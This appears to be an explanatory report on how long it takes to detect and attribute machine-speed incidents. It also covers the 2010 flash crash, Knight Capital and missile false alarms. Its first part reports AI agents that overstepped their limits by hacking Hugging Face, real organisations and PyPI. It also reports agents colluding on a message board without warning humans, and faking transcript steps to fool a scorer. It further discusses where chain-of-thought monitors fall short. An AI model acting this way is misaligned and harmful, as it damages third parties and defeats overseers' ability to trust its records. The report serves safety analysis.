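The table below shows the delay from five possible starting points. For OpenAI, the delay runs to 20 July, when it made the connection. For Hugging Face, it runs to the last action on 13 July. The Hugging Face figures are upper limits because the company had cut the agents off by then.

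| Starting point | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May: an agent tries a leaked Hugging Face token | 61 days | 68 days |
| 26 May: agents use leaked tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face | 48 days | 55 days |
| 26 June: agents take control of OpenAI's package server | Not applicable | 24 days |
| 8 July: agents get back onto the internet | 5.6 days | 12 days |
| 11 July: the first secrets leak from Hugging Face's servers | 2.4 days | 9 days |

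For Hugging Face, the most sensible starting point is 11 July, when the agents first got secrets out of its servers. The 2.4-day delay was short compared with the 14-day median for ordinary intrusions, but the agents still had time to copy private source code.

The start date is harder to judge in OpenAI's case. OpenAI has found no evidence that the acts of 26 May were connected with the July attack, which favours a start in July. But the earlier date matters more to an overseer, and the delay counting from 26 May was at least 55 days.

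The choice of starting date also changes the explanation for the delay. Counting from 26 May, people at OpenAI saw misbehaviour almost immediately, but the company took nearly all of the 55 days to understand what its agents were doing, so better sensors would have saved very little time. Counting from 11 July, OpenAI received no alarm for more than eight days and then made the connection in about a day, so better sensors would have helped a great deal.

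OpenAI believes it now has such a sensor. It has expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out as they work) and calculated that the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI made the calculation after it knew what to look for.

### What the outside investigators found

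OpenAI let three researchers study the agents' records at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

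*The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based largely on METR's data, quotes three agents that considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried. In a conspiracy of 700 people, somebody would probably have told the authorities. Overseers cannot assume that a larger group of agents is likewise more likely to give itself away.

The agents also altered some of the records. METR found that about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined contained at least one faked step, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The faked steps that METR saw were small tests, meant to fool the program that the agents believed would check their work. METR saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, but the faked steps would still have misled someone reading the transcripts later.

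This finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR's evidence is more specific and includes a transcript in which a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI and METR may be describing different logs. METR adds that the agents had to prepare the trick first and that the transcript shows those steps, so a careful reader could tell where it becomes unreliable.

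METR and OpenAI also describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so they could pass off a fake solution as real. On either account, nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The investigation has limits. METR relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, and it says those models are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, though METR reported that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed except where the text says so. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting choices.

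METR's remit did not cover how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the dates of the alerts at OpenAI and the account of how staff responded come from the company itself. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, but nobody independent of the company has published a review of its response.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 test runs. Staff found signs of unexpected internet access that day and stopped all cybersecurity tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents involving six runs, or about one in every 23,500.

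In each case, a Claude model was supposed to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, had left the internet open. Claude searched for its target online and broke into the systems of three real organisations.

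The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. Finding it took about a day once someone looked. Anthropic had the evidence all along, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had watched some high-risk tests in real time and had usually run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a check every few hours could have caught them in progress.

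Anthropic notified the three victims on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions either. The models had used basic methods, such as trying weak passwords. In the most serious case, they reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Hugging Face had found a far more capable intruder within days, but it had security specialists and AI to sort its alerts, and many organisations have neither.

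One automated defence did work quickly. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry where programmers share Python software, and PyPI's security system removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude used credentials stolen from the scanner to get further into the company's systems.

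PyPI removed the package as malware, which stopped it from spreading, but Anthropic learned only in its July review that one of its models had been attacking people.

### The incident the search missed

Anthropic had used AI agents to search the 141,006 runs, but the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to carry out an independent investigation. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. The break-in had gone unnoticed for six to eight months.

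Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is good evidence that Anthropic does not have many similar incidents left to find. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of incidents. Anthropic designed the search after seeing the four cases, so finding them again was a weak test of the search. Claude also made the final judgement, and a model can misread such transcripts.

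### Revising the account of what Claude believed

In July, Anthropic explained the incidents mainly as a mistake in setting up the tests. The company wrote that Claude had been told it was in a simulation and believed that the real systems it found were part of the exercise. Anthropic based this on Claude's written reasoning.

Anthropic revised that account in September after further experiments, concluding that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. The researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it carried on in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of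 individual actions without the earlier context, and those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. In July, it had seemed encouraging that an unreleased research model stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic became less optimistic after researchers re-ran the episode and the model usually kept attacking, so the original outcome may have been luck.

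The same problem affected detection. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents from its July review. Monitors that block actions as they happen would have caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. This result is a reason for caution about OpenAI's confidence in chain-of-thought monitoring, which works well when an agent writes that it is cheating, but less well when the agent has mistakenly concluded that its actions are harmless.

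The revision also matters for attribution. Anthropic had the complete transcripts, the models themselves and a staff of specialists, yet it revised its explanation of the models' behaviour within weeks. A government that had to judge why another country's AI system had attacked it would have far less information.

### Other cases

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a check for unexpected access would not have caught these actions.

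Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, which gave the police little reason to find out who had sent it. Tools that look for intruders would have found nothing, because no break-in had taken place. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

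### What the cases have in common

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic recognised an attack on an outside organisation while it was happening, although both had records of their agents' actions. Both started looking because of someone else's discovery or a different problem. Hugging Face's disclosure of the intrusion put it in contact with OpenAI, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and preparations for METR's investigation turned up the fourth incident. If Hugging Face had missed the intruder or not disclosed the intrusion, some of the other cases might still be unknown.

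These discoveries depended on companies being willing to talk to each other and publish embarrassing details. States in a dispute might do neither. OpenAI identified its agents by asking the victim about stolen credentials, but a military whose agent had broken into a rival's network might not want to ask. Discovery could therefore take much longer between states, although a government that already expected an attack might watch its networks more closely than these victims did.

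All the incidents happened in tests or internal use, often with safeguards switched off and with instructions to hack something. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software that ship with its products. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would attack anyone. They also don't show how long a hostile agent could stay hidden from people, because METR saw the agents trying mainly to fool an automated scorer and Anthropic found no attempts at concealment. As with human intruders, any count leaves out the incidents nobody found.

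The table lists the dates of the main cases. Anthropic has not given an exact date for the PyPI upload, which took place between April and the July review.

| Case | First act | First alarm | Recognition | Who noticed | How |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server | 26 June | 27 June | 5 July | OpenAI | The server crashed and staff inspected it |
| Hugging Face breach, as seen by the victim | 11 July | During the attack | 13 July, probably | Hugging Face | AI combined signals from several security systems |
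| Hugging Face breach, as seen by the attacker's owner | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | An alert about another intrusion led to matching credentials |
| Earliest incident in Anthropic's July review | April | None known | 24 July | Anthropic | Search of 141,006 test runs |
| Malicious package on PyPI | April to July | About an hour after upload | 24 July | PyPI's security system, then Anthropic | Automatic removal, then the same search |
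| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | None known | August | Anthropic | Staff were gathering transcripts for METR |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | None known | About two months later | Anthropic | Investigation of tests and internal use |

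## What did flash crashes show about following events at machine speed?

The AI intrusions of 2026 went unnoticed for days or months, partly because outsiders could see no sign of them. In a financial market, by contrast, everyone watches the same prices. When trading programs drove American share prices down on 6 May 2010, thousands of people knew within minutes that something was wrong. Regulators still needed almost five months to publish an explanation, although they had far better records than most victims of an intrusion and the legal power to demand more.

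### Orders, futures and high-frequency traders

An order is an instruction to buy or sell. A market order trades at the best price available. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept. It can wait in the exchange's order book, the list of unfilled orders, until somebody takes it.

The 2010 crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A futures contract is an agreement to trade something at a fixed price on a later date. Each E-mini contract was worth about $50,000, and investors often sell them to protect themselves against a fall in the shares they own.

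High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold anything for long. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues identified 16 such accounts among the more than 15,000 that traded the E-mini that week. On the three days before the crash, those 16 made up about a third of all trading, and roughly 99 contracts changed hands every second. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 took one action every 11 seconds on their busiest day, so markets are the harder test of whether people can follow machines.

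### The crash, minute by minute

Share prices had been falling all day because investors were worried about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

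High-frequency traders and others bought the contracts at first, then tried to resell them. The price fell about 3 per cent between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, rapidly passing the same ones back and forth, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

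The sell program counted this trading as volume and, as CNNMoney (2010) reported, sold more when volume rose. With a 9 per cent target, it would sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to 27,000 contracts of trading. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but much of it now came from traders who wanted to sell what they had just bought. North's software made a similar mistake in the flash-war example, when it treated South's reaction to North's own probes as new evidence.

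By 2:45:28, buyers in the order book wanted fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, but the exchange did not match any. The price steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise. The sell program kept running until about 2:51, well into the recovery.

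Individual shares fell further. Many firms had set their trading systems to stop if prices moved too fast, because a sudden jump can be a data error. Staff then had to decide whether to trust the data before switching the systems back on. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. The E-mini was back near its earlier level by 3:08.

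### Two views of the same prices

Some traders were looking at old prices. The New York Stock Exchange sends its quotes, the prices at which traders offer to buy and sell, to a public feed that combines quotes from all the exchanges. It also sells faster private feeds. ForexLive (2010) reported that, for more than five minutes from 2:44, the exchange's public quotes in 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 or more seconds late. The private feeds were delayed by an average of 0.008 seconds.

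Suppose a share fell from $40 to $38 in ten seconds. At the end, a broker on the public feed might still have seen a buyer at $40, while a trader on the private feed saw $38. Even if both had kept perfect logs of their screens, an investigator would find different prices for the same second. To reconcile them, the investigator would need to know when the exchange issued each quote and when it reached each screen.

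aiCIO's *NYSE Confirms Price Reporting Delays That Contributed to the Flash Crash* explains that brokers must seek the best available price for their clients, so a late quote can lead them to send an order for a price that no longer exists. Nanex, a market-data company, found delays of more than 30 seconds and calls them a prime cause of the crash. The regulators' staff examined the delays but did not treat them as a main cause. The late quotes cannot explain how the fall began, since the E-mini was already falling by 2:41, but they may have made it worse in individual shares.

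### How long the investigation took

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash together. The CFTC's chairman described the large seller's trading to Congress on 11 May, five days after the crash. His staff could find the seller quickly because all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, which records the accounts on both sides of each trade.

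The share market took longer because many exchanges and private venues traded the same shares and kept records in different formats. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes how staff had to collect and check hundreds of millions of data points. After 12 days they had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, but could not completely rule out any of them.

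The table shows how long it took to reach each stage. The dates of the two reports come from the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

| Stage | Date | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Traders see prices collapse | 6 May 2010 | Minutes |
| CFTC chairman describes the large seller | 11 May 2010 | 5 days |
| Preliminary report | 18 May 2010 | 12 days |
| Full report | 30 September 2010 | 147 days |
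| Prosecutors announce charges against Navinder Sarao | 21 April 2015 | 1,811 days |

Neither report mentioned Sarao, who traded from his parents' house near London. According to American prosecutors, he used a program to place large sell orders slightly above the market price, move them as the price moved and cancel them before anyone could buy. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders think many people want to sell. On the day of the crash he ran the program for more than two hours and switched it off at about 2:40. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

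His orders were hard to find because so few became trades. Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade over four days, but not of the orders that were never filled. The regulators had order book data, but their early work concentrated on the ten accounts that had bought the most and the ten that had sold the most, and a trader who buys back what he sells might not be on either list. An outside trader who had studied market data on his own eventually reported the pattern to the CFTC.

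### What caused the crash?

In their full report, the SEC and CFTC staff concluded that the large sell program hit a market already short of buyers, and that high-frequency traders' rapid reselling added to the fall. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, summed this up in his statement *Crash Cart* as "no one culprit".

The size of the sell order alone cannot explain the crash. The same fund company had sold a similar number of contracts earlier in the year without causing one, but that time it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

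Kirilenko and colleagues largely defend the high-frequency traders. In their data, the traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The statistical relationship between their holdings and price changes was also much the same during the fall as on the three previous days. On slides for an early version of the study, also called *The Flash Crash*, the researchers wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash".

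A program can do more harm in a market with few buyers even if it behaves as it did the day before. Just before the five-second pause, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped sharply again. The study shows that these traders did not change their behaviour, but their usual behaviour may still have done harm.

The study and the official report are not independent. The report is based partly on an early version of the study, and all four of the study's authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The agreement between the study and the report that the large sell order set off the crash is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

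Critics of the official account put more blame on the high-frequency traders. Themis Trading, a brokerage, used the staff's own figures to argue that the high-frequency traders inflated the volume by trading so rapidly, which made the sell program finish in 20 minutes. Nanex, which worked from market data, argued that the large seller never submitted orders that would trade immediately and only placed orders that waited for buyers. But two economists who studied the seller's own trades, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, found that half of its orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. Their evidence is more direct, so Nanex was probably wrong about this. Themis's objection is stronger, because the staff themselves said that the program reacted to volume.

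When the charges against Sarao became public, the CFTC said he had helped create the imbalance between sell and buy orders that led to the crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later examined the individual messages traders sent to the exchange, including cancelled orders, and concluded that his spoofing was unlikely to have caused the crash. The best-supported explanation is still that a large, badly designed sell program set off the crash in a nervous market, and other programs made the fall steeper.

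### Knight Capital's faulty server

After the 2010 flash crash, investigators had to work out which of thousands of traders had started it. Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had a simpler problem on 1 August 2012 because the faulty system was its own. The firm still took about 45 minutes to stop the system and lost more than $460 million.

The SEC's later order against Knight describes how it happened. Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. The software reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician failed to copy the new software to one of the servers. When the market opened at 9:30, the setting switched on Power Peg on that server.

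Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until the order was complete. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, so the old function no longer stopped when an order was complete. In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second.

Knight's systems sent a warning before the market opened, 89 minutes before the first bad trade. From 8:01 that morning, they sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody recognised the warning. Better sensors would not have helped, because the emails already named the faulty function.

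Once trading began, Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the system was running. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. The tool Knight used to watch its positions relied on people to notice a problem and raised no automatic alert about the firm's total exposure.

Knight owned the system, had its records and had the authority to switch it off. Victims of an AI attack would have none of these advantages. Knight also made the problem worse by acting on a wrong diagnosis, when its first attempted repair spread the fault from one server to eight.

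### Later flash crashes

On 15 October 2014, a similar disturbance hit the market for US government bonds (Treasuries), one of the most heavily traded in the world. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year Treasuries, which falls when their price rises, dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. Such a large, quick move was extraordinary for that market, and no news at the time explained it.

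Five agencies, including the Treasury, the SEC and the CFTC, took almost nine months to publish a joint report. They found no single cause. Automated trading firms accounted for more than half of the trading during those minutes, and the number of orders waiting in the book had fallen sharply beforehand. No regulator routinely collected data on individual Treasury trades then, so investigators had to request it from the trading platforms. American brokers began reporting their Treasury trades to a central system in July 2017.

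A typing error set off a later crash in Europe. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to a program that would sell the shares in small batches. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order, and Swedish shares briefly fell by as much as 8 per cent.

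The trader had dismissed a pop-up without having to scroll through all its warnings. British regulators, who fined Citigroup two years later, also found that the staff monitoring its trades had taken too long to pass on alerts. Citigroup had had years to learn from Knight, but a correct warning again failed to stop the program.

### Recording every order

On 26 May 2010, 20 days after the flash crash, the SEC proposed a common record of American share trading. It adopted the rule on 11 July 2012 and approved a detailed plan on 15 November 2016. The exchanges reported that they had finished the system, called the Consolidated Audit Trail, in July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash.

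Exchanges and brokers report every step of an order to the consolidated audit trail, including when a customer places it, when one firm passes it to another, and any change, cancellation or trade. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that each firm gives the order its own identifier and the system links these identifiers into a chain. The older system through which regulators request records from brokers covers only completed trades. The audit trail also includes cancelled orders, so investigators can use it to look for spoofing.

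To put events from different firms in order, investigators need the firms' clocks to agree. The E-mini data that Kirilenko and colleagues used recorded times only to the nearest second, but one exchange had handled all the trades and numbered them in sequence. Separate firms don't share such a numbering. The audit trail's rules require most brokers to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, and exchanges within a tenth of a millisecond. For orders that people enter by hand, the limit is one second.

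If one broker's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and another's is 50 milliseconds slow, two events almost 100 milliseconds apart can appear in the wrong order. The New York exchange's private feeds had an average delay of 8 milliseconds in 2010, so a program could have received a quote and reacted to it well within that gap. The records would still show what each firm did, but perhaps not which of two fast programs acted first, and that could be the most important question in a dispute between two states.

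The system has cost far more to run than the roughly $55.8 million a year that the SEC estimated in 2016. The exchanges approved a budget of over $248 million for 2025 and, after cuts, about $156 million for 2026. One reason for the higher cost is that the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, while the 2016 plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year.

Critics also object to the system's effect on privacy. The American Securities Association, which represents financial firms and has challenged the system's funding in court, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The SEC stopped requiring the collection of social security numbers in 2020, and of names and addresses in January 2026. Investigators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades across many brokers, but they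 must ask a broker who the customer is. This protects investors if somebody steals the data, but it slows attribution.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it, and funding it with money from Congress. SIFMA, a trade association for brokers and banks, had urged this in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, blaming the present arrangement for excessive costs and closed decision-making. Firms would still report much the same data. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), they would also have to check their clocks before the market opens and during the day, and keep records of those checks for three years. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the SEC has set no date for a final rule.

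The audit trail covers shares and options but not futures. The 2010 crash began in a futures contract, and Sarao's spoofing took place there too. An investigator reconstructing the same crash today would still have to combine the audit trail with separate records from the futures exchange.

### Where markets differ from conflicts

An exchange receives every order sent to it and knows which member firm sent it. Nobody has a similar view of hostile acts between two states, and attackers try to hide. Everyone could see at once that something was wrong when the E-mini's price fell, but no public price shows that a password has been stolen or a file copied.

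Exchanges can also undo some of the damage by cancelling trades, whereas nobody can undo the theft of a secret or the destruction of a radar. After the 2010 crash, they cancelled trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from the 2:40 level. In 2012, their rules for deciding which trades to cancel gave Knight less relief, covering only six stocks.

Markets also have a natural brake, because very low prices attract buyers who hope to profit. Trading pauses, which American regulators extended to individual shares after the 2010 flash crash, give those buyers time to arrive. A conflict may lack this brake, because a sign of weakness can attract another attack.

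This suggests that an unsanctioned conflict would take longer to understand than a flash crash, though a government that feared war would probably assign more people to the work. The government would also be under much more pressure to decide quickly. In 2010, investigators could take months because the market had largely recovered within half an hour. On the evening of the crash, one of the most popular explanations was that a trader had typed "billion" instead of "million".

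## Why did missile-warning systems report attacks that were not happening?

Officers who watch for nuclear missiles have only minutes to work out what they are seeing, much less time than investigators of a flash crash have. During the Cold War, a missile fired from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could have arrived much sooner. Three times in 1979 and 1980, American forces went on alert because warning screens showed hundreds or thousands of incoming missiles, although nobody had launched any. Officers recognized each alarm as false within minutes, and how they did so is well documented.

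### How the United States watched for missiles

Satellites first detected the heat of a missile's engine shortly after launch, and radars on the ground then tracked the missile. A bright reflection can set off a heat sensor, but it will not appear on radar as an object flying towards North America. The radar is therefore an independent channel, a second source of evidence with different causes of error.

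Four command posts used this evidence. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, received data from every sensor. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The Pentagon had its own command centre and an alternate in Maryland. SAC and the two Pentagon centres received direct data only from the satellites and the PAVE PAWS radars, which looked for missiles launched from submarines. For everything else they depended on NORAD, which analysed the data and sent them the number of missiles it had counted.

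When a sensor picked up something odd, the duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference to compare what they saw. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and some forces took protective steps. A missile attack conference would have added the president.

US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alarms and reported the number of conferences over 18 months in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

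| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The officers held almost seven routine conferences a day and considered a possible threat about every four days, but none of these events was an attack. Less sensitive sensors would have raised fewer alarms but might have missed a launch. Because real attacks are so rare, almost any alarm was bound to be false.

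Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and reported a missile that would land off the coast of Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call at four in the morning. Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that only one of the three West Coast radars had reported the missile, but that it had done so "with high confidence". According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told Brzezinski that the experience was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

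On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that the possible paths American computers calculated for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. That missile was real, and officers only had to work out where it was going. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 were stranger because they began inside NORAD's own computers.

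### A simulated war on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing new software with a simulated world war. The test was supposed to run on an offline backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force, but the simulated missiles appeared on the live warning screens, and NORAD's computers passed them on to the other posts. The screens showed about 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. At least ten fighter aircraft took off, and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him.

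In a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter how the officers had found the error. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed conditions that could not have occurred in a real mass attack. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them had detected none. The conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from the first appearance of the test data to NORAD's formal assessment.

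The command posts' screens matched that day because they all showed the output of the same computers, so their agreement was not evidence of an attack. An officer who had phoned another post to ask whether it could see the missiles too would have heard "yes". Officers could find the mistake only by checking the data that came directly from the sensors.

Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

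Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. But Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but he had the records and admitted other mistakes in the same memo, so he is more likely to be right. Later writers may have confused the incident with the one in June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines.

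The best-known story about these alarms is doubtful too. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) made this story its headline, but historians now question it. Its date is also uncertain. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) places the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), in much the same article a month later, moved it to 3 June 1980.

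### The 46-cent chip

On 28 May 1980 SAC's screen showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same time the alternate Pentagon centre's screen showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, and NORAD began looking for a fault. Six days later, at about 2:25 in the morning, false indications of missiles appeared again and lasted longer. The times below come from Brown's account in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) and a NORAD talking paper, Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*.

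| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| Soon after | The screen clears, NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything, and the crews stop their engines but stay on board |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
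| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| 24 | The duty officer upgrades it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force personnel told the senators' investigators that every post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, and they gave three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing. The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce. For example, the Pentagon's screen at one point showed 220 missiles, all of them already landed. And the posts were receiving very different numbers from one another.

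Officers had three reasons to doubt the June warning: the sensors reported no attack, the numbers made no sense, and the fault affected each post differently. In November they had only the first, because the simulated war was designed to look like a real attack and appeared on every screen. A fault that sent every post the same believable numbers would also have left officers with only the first reason.

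The alert continued after the error was recognised. The senators found that the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to close the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But such a conference sets off protective steps, and this one caused Pacific Command's plane to take off. By the senators' account, NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack, but Budura's times put the take-off about two minutes before NORAD's final statement.

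NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error, which recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. A program that NORAD had installed to catch a repeat failed to identify the error, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the displays, yet SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes.

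### A test message that looked like an attack

Investigators traced the June alarms to a faulty 46-cent circuit in the machine that turned NORAD's results into messages. NORAD sent these messages constantly so that other posts could tell the lines were working. Each had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so a routine test of the line could show 200 incoming missiles.

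NORAD had the best evidence about the supposed attack, but it was the only command post that could not see the alarm. Its screen received data by another route and showed no false missiles in June. When SAC called on 3 June to ask about the attack, NORAD was looking at different information and had no way to display what it had sent.

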